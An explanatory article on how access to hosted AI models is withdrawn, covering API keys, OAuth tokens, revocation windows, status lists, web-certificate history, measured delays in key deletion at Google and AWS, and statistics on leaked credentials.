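# Revoking access to AI models: API keys, tokens, licences and shutdown

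## Credentials for AI models and what it means to revoke them

Revoking access to an AI model means withdrawing a person's, company's or program's permission to use it. A trained model consists of a very large file of numbers, the model weights, and running it to produce output (inference) takes a great deal of computing power. Most people therefore use the most capable models as hosted models, which run on servers that the provider owns or rents and that customers send requests to over the internet. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, offer their main models this way. The customer never holds the weights, only a credential, which is data that a program presents to show that it may use the service. Whoever runs the server can revoke access by no longer accepting that credential.

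People who chat with a model on a website use a credential without noticing, because their browser sends it after they sign in, while developers handle their credentials directly. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests a service accepts from other programs, and an API key is a long-lived secret string that identifies an account or project to the service. Legislators and researchers have proposed using the provider's power to refuse these requests as part of a kill switch, a prepared means of stopping an AI system quickly. How much refusing requests could contribute depends on what stops when a credential no longer works.

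### One request, from client to reply

Suppose a small publisher uses a script to have Claude summarise incoming manuscripts. The script, called the client, creates a message with the name of a model, a limit on the length of the reply and the text of the manuscript. It puts the API key in a header, a labelled line sent before the message. Anthropic's *Authentication* and OpenAI's *API Overview* both give the content of this line as the word "Bearer" followed by the key.

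Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define a bearer token as one that everyone who possesses it can use in the same ways, without also having to prove possession of a cryptographic key. An API key sent as a bearer token therefore works for anyone who has a copy, and a thief's request contains the same key as the publisher's.

The request can fail before anyone looks at the key. Cloudflare, a company that relays and filters traffic for other firms, stands in front of Anthropic's own servers, and according to Anthropic's *Claude API errors* it turns away an oversized message with error 413 before the API servers receive it. A message of normal size goes on to the gateway, the server where the provider takes in API traffic and applies its rules. (The checks that follow come in their logical order; a given provider may run them in another order or spread them over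 several machines.)

The verifier, the server or device that decides whether to accept a credential, sits at the gateway or just behind it. According to the *Glossary* that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes with its digital identity guidelines, the verifier must check that the secret belongs to the account and that the account is active. If a key is malformed, revoked or expired, Anthropic's API returns error 401 and does not process the manuscript.

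If the request passes, the provider then checks whether the account may use the requested model or function, and returns error 403 if it may not. At about the same stage, the API can return 402 for a billing problem or 429 if the customer has hit a rate limit or the monthly spending cap for its tier. The gateway then sends the request to a model server, a machine with the weights loaded in memory, which runs inference and returns the summary. Overload or a timeout can still stop the request there. If the reply is streamed, an error can cut it off even after the server has sent code 200, which normally signals success. Cancelling a key would cut short a summary already under way only if the provider checks the key again after the request starts.

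The credential check is authentication, which is meant to establish who is making the request, and the permission check is authorisation, which determines what they may do. With a bearer key, the verifier can identify the key's owner but can't confirm that the owner sent the request.

Error codes do not cleanly separate authentication from authorisation either. The web standard labels 401 "Unauthorized", though it usually reports a failure of authentication. Anthropic also returns 401 to some organisations whose key is valid but whose settings forbid calls made directly from a browser. It returns 404 both when a workspace (a subdivision of a customer's account) does not exist and when it exists but is closed to the key's owner, so the code alone does not show whether the workspace is gone or the owner has lost access to it.

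### Tokens

The other main kind of credential is the access token, which is usually short-lived and which an authorisation server issues for stated uses. It is modelled on OAuth, a family of internet standards for letting one program use another service on somebody's behalf. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft intended to replace the 2012 version, describes the practice that OAuth was meant to end. People gave each application their password, so to shut out one application they had to change the password, which shut out all the others as well.

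Under OAuth, an application requests access and the account owner approves. The application then sends proof of that approval to the authorisation server, which issues an access token. The application presents this token to the server that holds the data or runs the service, and that server checks the token and responds. Many applications also receive a longer-lived refresh token, which they send only to the authorisation server and use only to get a new access token when the old one expires. Once the refresh token itself expires, the application needs a new approval.

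AI providers have adapted the pattern for programs that run unattended. If the publisher's script runs at a cloud company, it can send Anthropic a signed statement of identity from that company and receive an access token in exchange. The token expires in minutes, according to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, and the script stores no permanent Anthropic key that a thief could steal. Anthropic concedes that a long-lived secret earlier in the process, such as a fixed cloud password that can obtain identity statements, can undermine the arrangement.

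Tokens add a second way to revoke access. The verifier can refuse the current token, and the authorisation server can decline to issue the next one. Refusing the current token is harder when it is self-contained, meaning it is signed so that a verifier can accept it without contacting the issuer.

### Revocation, expiry, rotation, suspension and deletion

Revoking a credential means cancelling it before it would have expired. NIST describes revocation as "the removal of the binding between the authenticator and a subscriber account". The guideline concerns people signing in to accounts, and it uses "authenticator" for the thing the user possesses, but the definition also fits an API key. If the publisher finds its key in a public code file and cancels it three weeks before it would have expired, the publisher has revoked the key.

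If the publisher creates a key with a seven-day life, the key stops working after seven days without anyone having to revoke it. On Anthropic's platform, nobody can change the expiry date after creating the key or reactivate the key once it has expired. A customer's administrators can often set a maximum life for all of the organisation's keys. The French developer Mistral AI offers this through its *API key expiration policy*, which is off by default. If an organisation sets a 90-day maximum, a key created without an expiry date expires after 90 days.

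Rotation means replacing one key with another. The publisher creates a new key, puts it into the script, confirms that requests succeed and only then deletes the old one. This order keeps the script running, but both keys work until the old one is deleted, so a developer who skips the last step hasn't revoked anything.

Suspension is reversible. Suppose the publisher notices odd requests on a Friday evening and presses Disable, which marks the key as inactive. On Monday the publisher learns that a new intern was testing the script, and presses Re-enable to make the same key valid again. NIST allows a credential to be suspended when compromise is only suspected, and holds that failing to cancel a compromised credential usually does more harm than cancelling a sound one by mistake. The option to suspend makes that advice easier to follow, because a false alarm causes some downtime but doesn't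 require installing a new key.

Deleting a key is permanent. When the publisher closes a project and deletes its key, Anthropic archives the key but still shows it in the list of keys, marked as archived. Deleting a live key revokes it, but an expired key has already stopped working, so deleting it only updates the records.

### Five levels of withdrawal

A credential is the smallest unit of access that a provider or customer can withdraw. Withdrawing access at a broader level stops more use, and fewer people have the power to do it.

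| What someone withdraws | Who can do it | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| One credential | The key's owner, the customer's administrator or the provider | The account's other credentials |
| One account | The customer's administrator for a member or a program; the provider for the whole customer | Other accounts, and any key that does not depend on the removed one |
| One capability | The customer's administrator for a key or role; the provider for one customer or for everybody | The rest of the service |
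| One served model | The provider, or a cloud company that operates the service itself | Other models, and sometimes the same model on another platform |
| The computing power | Whoever controls the machines | Any copy of the model on other machines |

The scope of the first level depends on how the customer assigns keys. If five scripts share one key, cancelling it stops all five, which is the same problem passwords have.

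Within a customer's account, the type of key determines when it stops working. A personal key on Anthropic's platform carries the permissions of one member of the organisation and stops working when that member loses access. If the organisation later invites the person back, the old keys still do not work. A service account gives a program its own identity, and its keys stop working when an administrator archives the account. Older workspace keys, which Anthropic still accepts but discourages, are not tied to any one person and keep working after their creator has left, so an administrator who removes a departing employee may leave a working key behind. The provider can also close the customer's whole account. NIST tells the operators of account systems to cancel credentials promptly when they determine that a holder is no longer eligible.

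A client can lose a capability but keep its account and key. OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions* sets out three levels for a key that belongs to a user (All, Restricted and Read Only), and the user can change the level of an existing key. The key itself stays the same but permits fewer actions. OAuth limits access through scope, the list of uses attached to an access token. An application with a read-only scope can read data but not change it. Providers also withdraw functions from all customers at once. The API version that Anthropic dated October 21, 2026 no longer accepts the "temperature" setting, which governs how random a model's output is. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, any request that includes the setting gets an error.

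Withdrawing a served model makes every credential useless for that model. Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Opus 4.1 on June 5, 2026 and carried it out on August 5; requests that name the model on the Claude API now get a 404. The company promises customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models, though withdrawal would work just as well without warning. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of the service set their own retirement dates, so a model can disappear from one platform and stay on another. Retired models also continue to exist after they stop being served, because Anthropic has committed to preserving their weights, and it hopes to offer them again some day.

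At the last level, whoever controls the machines can switch them off or give them other work, and every request to every model on them then fails, even with a valid key. The provider often has this control. If it rents its servers, the cloud company can also shut them down, and may check credentials as well. For example, when customers reach Claude through the platform on AWS, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon's own permission system authorises the request. Switching off machines is the least selective of the five measures, but it does not stop copied weights from running on someone else's hardware.

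### The holder keeps the secret

Return to the publisher. An editor copies the API key to a laptop at home and later leaves the firm. The administrator wants to end the editor's access and disables the key. In Anthropic's *Update API Key*, the command for this names the key by an identification number and changes its status to "inactive". The administrator does not need the secret to do it, and may never have seen it. (OpenAI, for one, returns the full value of a new service account key only once.)

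Revoking the key changes only its entry in the provider's records. The copy on the laptop stays the same, and the editor can still send it to the gateway in a request, but the verifier looks up the key, finds it inactive and returns a 401. If a colleague re-enables the key by mistake the next day, the editor's copy works again without any change to the laptop.

Revocation can be so effective because the publisher does not have to find the editor's copy of the key, or know how many others exist. The one change stops all of them from working. Getting a credential back is a separate task, and NIST treats it separately, recommending that after cancellation an operator retrieve or erase an authenticator that contains personal information. An employer can collect a smart card, but it has no comparable way to collect a string of characters or prove that no copies remain. The summaries that the editor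 obtained before the key stopped working also remain on the laptop.

Cancelling the key blocks only requests that reach a verifier with an up-to-date record. A server using a copy of the record made an hour earlier would go on accepting the editor's key until someone refreshed that copy.

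## Checking a credential online or trusting it offline

When an administrator disables a key, requests with that key fail only once the cancellation reaches the verifier. The revocation window is the time between the cancellation and the last request that a verifier accepts. Its length depends on where the verifier gets its information. The verifier can check with the issuer on every request, or it can rely only on what the credential contains. Most services do something in between. Checking more often shortens the window, but it puts more load on the issuer and cuts off more clients when the issuer goes down.

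### Asking the issuer on every request

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) sets out a standard way for a server to check whether a token is valid. If the publisher's script presents an access token that is only a random string, the server can learn nothing from the string itself. It therefore sends the token over an encrypted connection to the authorisation server's introspection endpoint, an address that answers such queries. The server must also present its own credential, because otherwise an attacker could submit guesses until the endpoint confirmed a valid token.

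The authorisation server finds the token in its records and runs every check that applies. It checks whether the token is within its validity period, whether anyone has revoked it, and whether the server asking about it may accept it. The reply contains a field called "active", set to true or false. A "true" may come with further details, such as the token's scope and expiry time. A "false" should come with nothing else, so the server that asked gets the same answer for a revoked token, an expired one and a string the authorisation server has never seen. The authorisation server should also answer "false" if it lacks the information to decide.

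Revoking the token changes one record, as with an API key, and the next lookup returns "false". This shortens the period in which a revoked token still has effect to the time the reply spends in transit, plus the time the server takes to finish any work it has already begun.

To check credentials online, the server must query the issuer for every request, and it cannot decide anything while the issuer is down. Richer therefore lets the server cache replies, storing each one and reusing it for a while. A client may then use a revoked token until the cached reply lapses. The server must not keep a reply past the token's expiry time, and Richer suggests that highly sensitive services turn caching off.

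Caching saves fewer lookups in a large service that spreads its traffic over many servers, unless the servers share a cache. If a client makes 20 requests a minute to a single server, and that server keeps each reply for 30 seconds, caching eliminates about nine lookups in ten. If a load balancer spreads the same requests at random over ten servers with separate caches, each server receives a request from the client only about once every 30 seconds, and caching eliminates about half the lookups.

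### A token that the server checks alone

A service can check a self-contained token without contacting the issuer. The most common format is the JSON Web Token (JWT), which Michael Jones, John Bradley and Nat Sakimura standardised in 2015. A signed JWT has a header that names the signature method, a set of statements called claims, and a signature. The claims usually identify the issuer, the person or program the token is about, and the service the token is meant for, and they give the times of issue and expiry.

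The authorisation server issues a token by writing the claims and signing them, typically with a private key that only it has. The verifier downloads the matching public key in advance. When the publisher's script sends its token, the verifier checks that the signature fits the claims, that it trusts the issuer, that the token is meant for this service and that the token has not expired. If all four checks pass, it accepts the request. The verifier doesn't contact the issuer, so the process is fast and works even while the issuer is offline.

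Suppose the script receives a one-hour token at 14:00 and the administrator cuts the script off at 14:05. The token is unchanged and its signature is still genuine, so the verifier keeps accepting it for another 55 minutes, until 15:00. The signature proves that the issuer made a statement at 14:00, but not that the issuer would make it again at 14:06. API Evangelist (2026), a blog about programming interfaces, describes revocation as "introducing fresher state at the enforcement point than the token carries". Here, that would require a message to reach the verifier after 14:05, and the pure design doesn't include one.

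Expiry also depends on the accuracy of the verifier's clock. To allow for clocks that disagree, the JWT standard lets verifiers accept a token shortly after it expires, usually by no more than a few minutes. Two minutes of leeway makes little difference to a one-hour token but lengthens the life of a five-minute token by 40 per cent.

In an emergency, an issuer can stop using its signing key and have verifiers discard the matching public key. Every token signed with that key then fails, including those of customers who have done nothing wrong. Even this takes time to reach every verifier, because each keeps its own copy of the public key.

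### What a revocation request promises

The OAuth standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a message for cancelling a token, intended mainly for cleaning up unused tokens. When a user logs out or uninstalls an application, the application notifies the authorisation server that it no longer needs its token. The server confirms the application's identity, checks that the token was issued to that application, and invalidates it. The message is not presented as a general defence against token theft.

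Revocation is supposed to invalidate a token immediately, but Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that it may reach some servers later than others, and they ask implementers to keep the delay short. Researchers have measured such delays at Google and Amazon. The application must stop using the token once it receives HTTP code 200, but a thief with a copy has no reason to obey that rule.

The authorisation server also returns code 200 for a token that was already invalid, on the reasoning that the purpose of the request has already been achieved. An application that garbles the token string by mistake can therefore get a 200 while the real token stays valid. If the reply is 503, meaning the service is unavailable, the application must assume that the token still exists and may try again later.

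The effect of cancelling one token on related tokens varies between authorisation servers. Servers that follow the standard must be able to revoke refresh tokens, but the ability to revoke access tokens is only recommended. A server that can revoke both should, when it cancels a refresh token, also cancel the access tokens based on the same approval. If a server can't revoke access tokens, they keep working until they expire. A server that cancels an access token may leave the refresh token active, and the application can then use it to obtain a new access token. Someone who wants to end an application's access should therefore cancel the refresh token and check whether the access tokens are cancelled with it.

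The request has to come from the application that holds the token, so it does little for a security team that wants to shut a stolen account out of everything. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), an individual's draft and not yet a standard, proposes a separate request for that case. An outside party, such as an incident-response tool or a company's sign-in service, would ask the authorisation server to revoke all of a user's tokens and make the user sign in again before issuing new ones.

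### Short-lived tokens

Lodderstedt and colleagues also describe a widely used compromise. The authorisation server issues short-lived, self-contained access tokens and checks its records only when a client sends a refresh token to get a new one. If the refresh token has been revoked, the server refuses. The lifetime of the access token therefore sets the revocation window.

Suppose a service has a million clients, each making 20 requests a minute. If verifiers check every request with the issuer, the issuer has to answer about 333,000 lookups a second. With one-hour tokens, each client renews once an hour, and the issuer handles about 278 renewals a second. With five-minute tokens, it handles about 3,333 a second, which is twelve times as many but only a hundredth of the load of checking every request.

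Suppose the issuer goes down for ten minutes, and verifiers refuse any token whose status or expiry they cannot accept. We assume that expiry times are spread evenly and that clients renew only when the old token expires.

| Design | Requests to the issuer per second | Longest revocation window | Clients locked out by the end of the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup on every request | 333,333 | Close to zero | All, within about 3 seconds |
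| Five-minute tokens | 3,333 | 5 minutes | All, within 5 minutes |
| One-hour tokens | 278 | 60 minutes | One in six (17%) |
| One-hour tokens, renewed after 30 minutes | 556 | 60 minutes | None |

A client that renewed its token just before the revocation has the longest window. If the revocation comes at a random moment, the average window is half as long, or 30 minutes for the one-hour tokens and two and a half minutes for the five-minute ones.

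Five-minute tokens do somewhat better than checking every request, although the lockout column makes them look equally bad. Clients lose an average of ten minutes of service during the outage under per-request checks, seven and a half minutes with five-minute tokens and 50 seconds with one-hour tokens. But some clients remain locked out after the outage ends. When the issuer returns, all million clients with five-minute tokens need a new one at once, and an issuer that can work at twice its normal rate takes another two and a half minutes to serve the last of them.

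With early renewal, shown in the last row of the table, clients replace a one-hour token when it still has 30 minutes left. No client's token then expires during a ten-minute outage, and the load only doubles. But the average revocation window rises from 30 minutes to 45, because a client whose access is revoked always holds a token with at least 30 minutes left. Early renewal doesn't help with five-minute tokens, since even one issued just as the outage begins expires halfway through it.

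The load figures matter less for a company that serves AI models than for a website that delivers small files. Each model request already occupies expensive processors, often for several seconds, and a lookup in a nearby database adds very little to that work. A provider that could run inference for 333,000 requests a second could probably handle 333,000 lookups. A stronger reason to avoid lookups is that they make every request depend on one more system. If that system fails, a large number of working model servers sit idle.

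### Lists of revoked tokens

The issuer can publish a signed list of revoked tokens instead of answering queries one at a time. Verifiers download the list periodically and check each incoming token against their own copy. The traffic then depends on the number of verifiers and how often they download the list, rather than on how many requests clients make.

A plain list of identifiers gets long, so *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) replaces the identifiers with positions in a row of bits. When the issuer creates a token, it writes a number and the address of the list into the token. If the token's number is 25,460, the verifier looks at bit 25,460, where 0 means valid and 1 means revoked. An issuer that also wants to mark tokens as suspended needs two bits for each token.

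A status list with one bit per token takes up 125 kB for a million tokens before compression. Long runs of zeros compress well, so the list shrinks sharply when the issuer has revoked few tokens. In a comparison by Looker and colleagues, a list for a million tokens with 1 per cent revoked compresses to about 14 kB, while an array of conventional 128-bit identifiers for the revoked tokens needs about 158 kB. When half of the tokens are revoked at random, compression doesn't shrink the list, but it is still far smaller than the array of identifiers, which needs 7.6 MB.

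Suppose the service with a million clients has 1,000 verifiers, and each downloads the list every five minutes. The issuer, or a company that hosts the list for it, then serves three to four downloads a second. This is a small fraction of the request rate that even one-hour tokens require, and tokens checked against the list can last for months.

The revocation window is longer than the download interval, though, because the issuer publishes new editions only at intervals. Suppose it publishes every five minutes, and a verifier downloads the current edition just before the next one appears and keeps it for five minutes. A token revoked right after that edition was published keeps working for almost ten minutes. Looker and colleagues offer an alternative in which verifiers count the five minutes from publication rather than download. This shortens the window to about five minutes, but all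 1,000 verifiers then request the new edition at the same moment.

Each list can contain two time limits. One, called "ttl" (time to live), is the number of seconds after which a verifier should look for a newer edition. The other, "exp", is the moment after which it must not use the old edition. The "ttl" value determines how long a revocation can go unnoticed on a normal day, and "exp" limits how long a verifier can rely on old information when it can't get a newer list. If an issuer set them to five minutes and one hour, a ten-minute outage would lock nobody out, but revocations made during the outage would not take effect until it was over. The sample list in the specification has a "ttl" of twelve hours and an "exp" 7,000 days after issue, about 19 years. The sample only illustrates the format, but a developer who copied those numbers would let a verifier that was cut off rely on the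 same list for that long.

Status lists also give more privacy than introspection. With introspection, each time a server checks a token, the issuer learns which token it is and which service it is being used at. A verifier that downloads a list covering a million tokens doesn't reveal which of them it has just received. But anyone who can download the list can estimate how many tokens the issuer has revoked and track that number over time. Looker and colleagues suggest adding decoy entries if an issuer wants to hide the number.

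The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has nearly finished the specification. Its steering group approved *Token Status List (TSL)* (2026) on June 4, 2026, according to the draft's document history. In early November 2026, the draft was still with the editors who prepare approved documents for publication.

### Pushed notices

With lists and short-lived tokens, verifiers don't learn of a revocation until somebody asks. The issuer can instead notify them as soon as it revokes a credential. Companies have long been able to do this inside their own systems, but they had no common standard for notices between organisations. When an employee signs in to an outside service through the employer's sign-in system, that service may keep the session open for days or weeks. According to the OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body for digital identity, services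 that relied on somebody else's sign-in had no way to receive security updates after the login.

The foundation announced three final specifications on September 16, 2025. The Shared Signals Framework defines how one system sends security notices to another. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines notices about changes to a session, and the third specification covers changes to an account. The foundation said that Apple, IBM and Okta were among the companies that had already adopted the protocols.

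Suppose the publisher's editors sign in to an AI service with their work accounts. When an editor leaves, the publisher's sign-in system ends the editor's session and sends the AI service a signed notice that the session is revoked. The draft *OpenID Shared Signals Framework 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, 2024) builds on two existing delivery standards, so the sign-in system can push the notice to the AI service, or the service can collect waiting notices at intervals. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (February 2026 draft) sets minimum requirements for products that exchange notices about revoked sessions and changed credentials.

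The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID CAEP 1.0* describes updates with which receivers "can attenuate access", so an AI service that receives a notice still has to find the session and close it. If the service has also issued API keys to the editor, it needs a rule linking them to the session, or the keys will keep working after the session ends.

Pushed notices create very little traffic. If the service with a million clients revokes one client in a thousand each day, it sends each verifier 1,000 notices a day, fewer than one a minute. The window can shrink to seconds as long as delivery works. But an hour without notices could mean either that nobody revoked anything or that the connection broke. Regular test messages solve part of this problem, because they stop arriving when the connection breaks. The verifier can then detect that its information is out of date, but somebody must have decided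 beforehand what it does next.

### When the verifier cannot ask

When a verifier can't check a credential's status, it can either accept the request (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed). If the publisher's script sends a request while the issuer is down, a fail-open server returns the summary and a fail-closed server returns an error.

Failing open keeps honest customers working through an outage, but it also lets a thief use a revoked token if they can block or overload the connection to the issuer. Failing closed prevents this, but any fault at the issuer then affects everybody, and an attacker who only wants to stop the service has a single target. The better choice depends on what the request can do. A service could reasonably fail open for summaries of manuscripts and fail closed for requests that create new keys or delete data.

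Standards writers disagree about how strictly to require verifiers to reject a token whose status they cannot determine. An earlier version of the status list draft said that a verifier "should" reject a token whose number lies beyond the end of the list. In January 2026 Orie Steele, one of the reviewers, asked why this wasn't a "must", and what it would mean to accept a token whose status nobody can determine. The current version requires the verifier to reject the token in that case. For other failed checks, such as a list that the verifier cannot validate, Looker and colleagues still write "should", which leaves room for an operator to fail open and accept the token.

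No standard can guarantee both instant revocation and uninterrupted service when the network can separate the issuer from the verifier. Suppose the link between them breaks at noon, and a request using the publisher's token reaches the verifier at 12:02. The verifier has received the same messages whether or not the administrator revoked the token at 12:01, so it has to treat the request the same way in both cases. If it accepts the request, it may have accepted a revoked token, and if it refuses, it may have interrupted a customer in good standing. Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved a general result of this kind in 2002, known as the CAP theorem (for consistency, availability and partition tolerance).

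An operator can choose a grace period, the time for which a verifier goes on accepting credentials after its last contact with the issuer. With a grace period of one hour, the service survives any outage shorter than an hour, but a client revoked during the outage can keep working for up to an hour. Lengthening the grace period lets the service survive longer outages but also gives revoked clients more time. While the network is working, an operator with a one-hour grace period can still cut off revoked clients much sooner, for example by pushing revocation notices to verifiers. The same trade-off applies to a chip that checks a signed licence by itself, except that months may pass between its contacts with the issuer.

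A provider can also keep the records and the verifier on one machine, with no network between them. Revocation is then immediate and needs no grace period. But every request has to pass through that machine, and all access stops when it fails. A backup machine brings back the problem of keeping two copies of the records in agreement.

### What happened to web certificates

Browser makers have faced these choices since the 1990s. When somebody opens a secure website, the site sends the browser a certificate, which is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a cryptographic key belongs to that web address. The browser checks the signature without contacting the authority, as a verifier does with a self-contained token. A thief who copies the site's private key can therefore impersonate the site until the certificate expires or the browser receives notice that it has been revoked.

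Certificate authorities began with revocation lists. In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), the cryptographer Ronald Rivest argued that the party accepting a certificate should decide how recent the evidence of its validity must be, because that party bears the risk if the certificate is bad. With a list, the authority controls this through its publishing schedule. Rivest also wanted the certificate's holder to supply the evidence, so that the accepting party would not have to search for it, and held that the simplest such evidence is a recently issued certificate. A website that obtained a new certificate every day would need no list for most purposes. Stolen keys were harder to handle, so Rivest proposed a separate service to record reports of compromise. Patrick McDaniel and Aviel Rubin replied in 2000 that Rivest's objections depended on assumptions about the setting,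 and that lists were the most efficient method in some environments.

Browsers took up online checks instead. Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a browser asks the authority about a single certificate, much as a server asks about a token through introspection. The main drawback, according to Looker and colleagues, is that the query reveals to a third party which site the person is visiting. In a variant called stapling, the website fetches a signed status reply and sends it with the certificate, as Rivest had recommended. This protects the visitor's privacy, but the browser gets an older reply.

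Most browsers made their online checks fail open because authorities' servers sometimes went down and hotel networks often blocked the check until the guest had signed in. A browser that failed closed would have left people without access to working sites. Adam Langley, who worked on security for Google's Chrome, argued in 2012 that failing open made the checks nearly useless against the attack that mattered most. Anyone able to intercept a person's connection to a bank can usually also intercept the query to the certificate authority and discard it. The checks also slowed page loading for everyone. Chrome stopped making them by default and began to receive a short list of important revocations through its update system, which amounts to a pushed notice.

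Langley's argument is strongest when an attacker controls the network between verifier and issuer. A company that hosts a model usually keeps its verifiers and records on its own private network, where a thief with a stolen API key cannot easily cut the link between them. The company also only has to update its own servers, whereas browser makers have to reach billions of devices that belong to other people. The history of certificates is therefore more useful for credentials that other people's machines check than for API keys.

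Since then, the web has largely abandoned the online check. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates and is the largest authority by number issued, shut down its OCSP service in August 2025. It cited privacy and the burden of running the service, which had received about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year. It now publishes revocations only as lists. In 2025, Firefox on desktop computers began downloading a compressed record of revoked certificates, so that it can check a certificate without sending a query. Chrome still distributes its own selection of revoked certificates.

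At the same time, certificate lifetimes have become shorter. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to lower the maximum in steps from 398 days to 47. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will reach 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt's standard certificates last 90 days, and it plans to reduce this to 45 by 2028. In January 2026 it also made certificates that last 160 hours, just under a week, available to everyone on request.

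The 160-hour certificates contain no address for checking revocation. A thief who steals the private key on the first day can use it for most of a week, and neither the site's owner nor Let's Encrypt can count on stopping this sooner. The advantage is that the browser doesn't have to contact a server to check for revocation, so there is no check that could fail open. The site does have to renew on time. If it replaces its certificate every three days, it can get through a Let's Encrypt outage of about three and a half days before visitors see warnings.

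## How long leaked and revoked keys keep working

The revocation window opens only when somebody cancels a key, and by then a thief may have had a copy for months. The full exposure has four parts. Someone has to notice the leak, the owner has to decide what to do and then do it, the cancellation has to reach every verifier, and jobs already running have to end. If the credential expires by itself, the first three parts together can last no longer than the life it had left when it leaked:

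exposure = min(notice + decide + spread, remaining life) + running jobs

Suppose someone uploads the publisher's script to a public code repository at 18:00 on a Friday with the API key still in it. A colleague sees the key at 09:00 on Monday. The administrator spends two hours finding out which scripts depend on the key and then deletes it. The deletion takes 16 minutes to spread, and the last job takes another ten to finish. The table compares this with a scanner that finds the key and cancels it within a minute, and with a key that nobody notices but that expires after 12 hours.

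| | Colleague notices on Monday | Scanner cancels the key | Nobody notices a 12-hour key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 63 hours | 1 minute | Never |
| Decide and act | 2 hours | None | Never |
| Spread or expiry | 16 minutes | 16 minutes | 12 hours at most |
| Running jobs | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total | 65 hours 26 minutes | 27 minutes | 12 hours 10 minutes at most |

If the provider made cancellation instant, the publisher's exposure would be 16 minutes shorter in either of the first two cases. That is 0.4 per cent of the exposure when a colleague has to notice the leak, and well over half when a scanner detects it.

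### Deleted keys at Google and Amazon

Deleted Google API keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes in a 2026 test for the security company Aikido, although Google Cloud tells customers that a deleted key can no longer make API requests. Joe Leon described the test in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. In each of ten trials over two days, Leon created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until several minutes had passed without a valid response. The shortest time a deleted key kept working was nearly 8 minutes, and the longest was nearly 23. Leon repeated some of the work a few weeks later to rule out a temporary network fault.

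A key's deletion reaches Google's servers at different times, and the sender cannot choose which server handles a request, so access fades unevenly. One minute after deletion, 79 per cent of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5 per cent in another. At four requests a second, those rates let through about 190 and 12 requests a minute. Even the lower rate could be enough for a thief, because a single request may be enough to download a file. If the key gives access to Gemini, Google's AI model, the thief can reach files that the customer has uploaded and conversations that Google has cached.

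Leon ran the first experiment from a home connection on the East Coast of the United States. For the second, Leon rented machines in three Google regions (the eastern United States, western Europe and South-East Asia) and sent requests from all three at once after deleting a key. In the first of five trials, 82 per cent of requests from the American machine succeeded during the first minute, compared with 60 per cent from the European machine and 32 per cent from the Asian one. Across the full window, the median success rate was 22 per cent from Asia and about 49 per cent from each of the other two regions. Leon had expected deleted keys to keep working for longer at greater distances from the United States, and could not explain the opposite result from outside Google. Requests from a machine in Singapore do not necessarily go to Google servers in Singapore.

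The delay depends on the type of key. Leon saw the same behaviour with keys for Google's maps and for its BigQuery database, but a newer format of Gemini key, beginning with "AQ.", stopped working about a minute after deletion. Keys for service accounts stopped after about five seconds. Leon takes this as a sign that Google could revoke the older keys faster too. That seems likely, although an outsider can't see how hard it would be to change a format that so many Google products use.

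Google closed Aikido's report as "won't fix". Leon understood Google's position to be that the delay is a known property of the system and not a security issue. That is reasonable when an owner retires a key on schedule, since nobody is trying to use it any more. It is much harder to defend when a key is stolen, because the customer can neither speed up the deletion nor confirm when it is complete.

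Deleted keys could also keep working for longer than Leon measured. The main test had only ten trials from one location, and Leon kept the request rate low to avoid burdening Google. A thief who sent more requests might find a server that still accepted the key after Leon's requests were all being rejected. Leon advises customers to assume that deletion takes 30 minutes and to watch the console for successful requests with the key during that time. Rejected requests are less informative because Google's traffic graph puts every request made with any deleted key under one label, "apikey:UNKNOWN". An investigator who sees activity there can't tell whether it comes from a thief or a forgotten script that still uses an old key.

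*IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency*, by Eduard Agavriloae, puts the comparable delay at AWS at about four seconds, and Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* also reports that permission changes take a few seconds to spread. That is ample time for an attacker to act using a program. An attacker could once use a deleted AWS key to create a new key before the deletion took effect, and the new key would keep working after the old one stopped. AWS has since fixed this, but Agavriloae reports that other permission changes can still be abused during the delay. A short delay in revoking a key that can create credentials may therefore do more harm than a long delay in revoking one that can only run a model.

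Access tokens and batch jobs can keep working after the key used to create them is revoked. An access token obtained with a Google service-account key lasts an hour by default, so the five-second figure doesn't apply to every client. OpenAI and Anthropic offer batch processing, in which a customer submits a large file of requests and the provider has up to 24 hours to process them. If the provider checks the key only when the batch arrives, revoking the key doesn't stop the batch, so the owner of a stolen key may also need to find and cancel any queued batches.

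### Leaked keys that nobody cancels

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, scans the changes that developers publish on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. According to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, developers exposed 28.65 million new secrets there in 2025, such as passwords, API keys and private cryptographic keys, 34 per cent more than the year before. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, up 81 per cent.

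GitGuardian also retests old leaks. In January 2025, nearly 70 per cent of the credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked, and a year later just over 64 per cent did. Owners had cancelled only about one in twelve of the remaining keys in that year, and at that pace half of the rest would still work in roughly eight years. GitGuardian also found that 66 per cent of the valid secrets from 2023 still worked, as did 70 per cent of those from 2024 and 77 per cent of those from 2025. Owners who cancel leaked keys seem to do so mostly in the first months, though the secrets from different years may not be strictly comparable.

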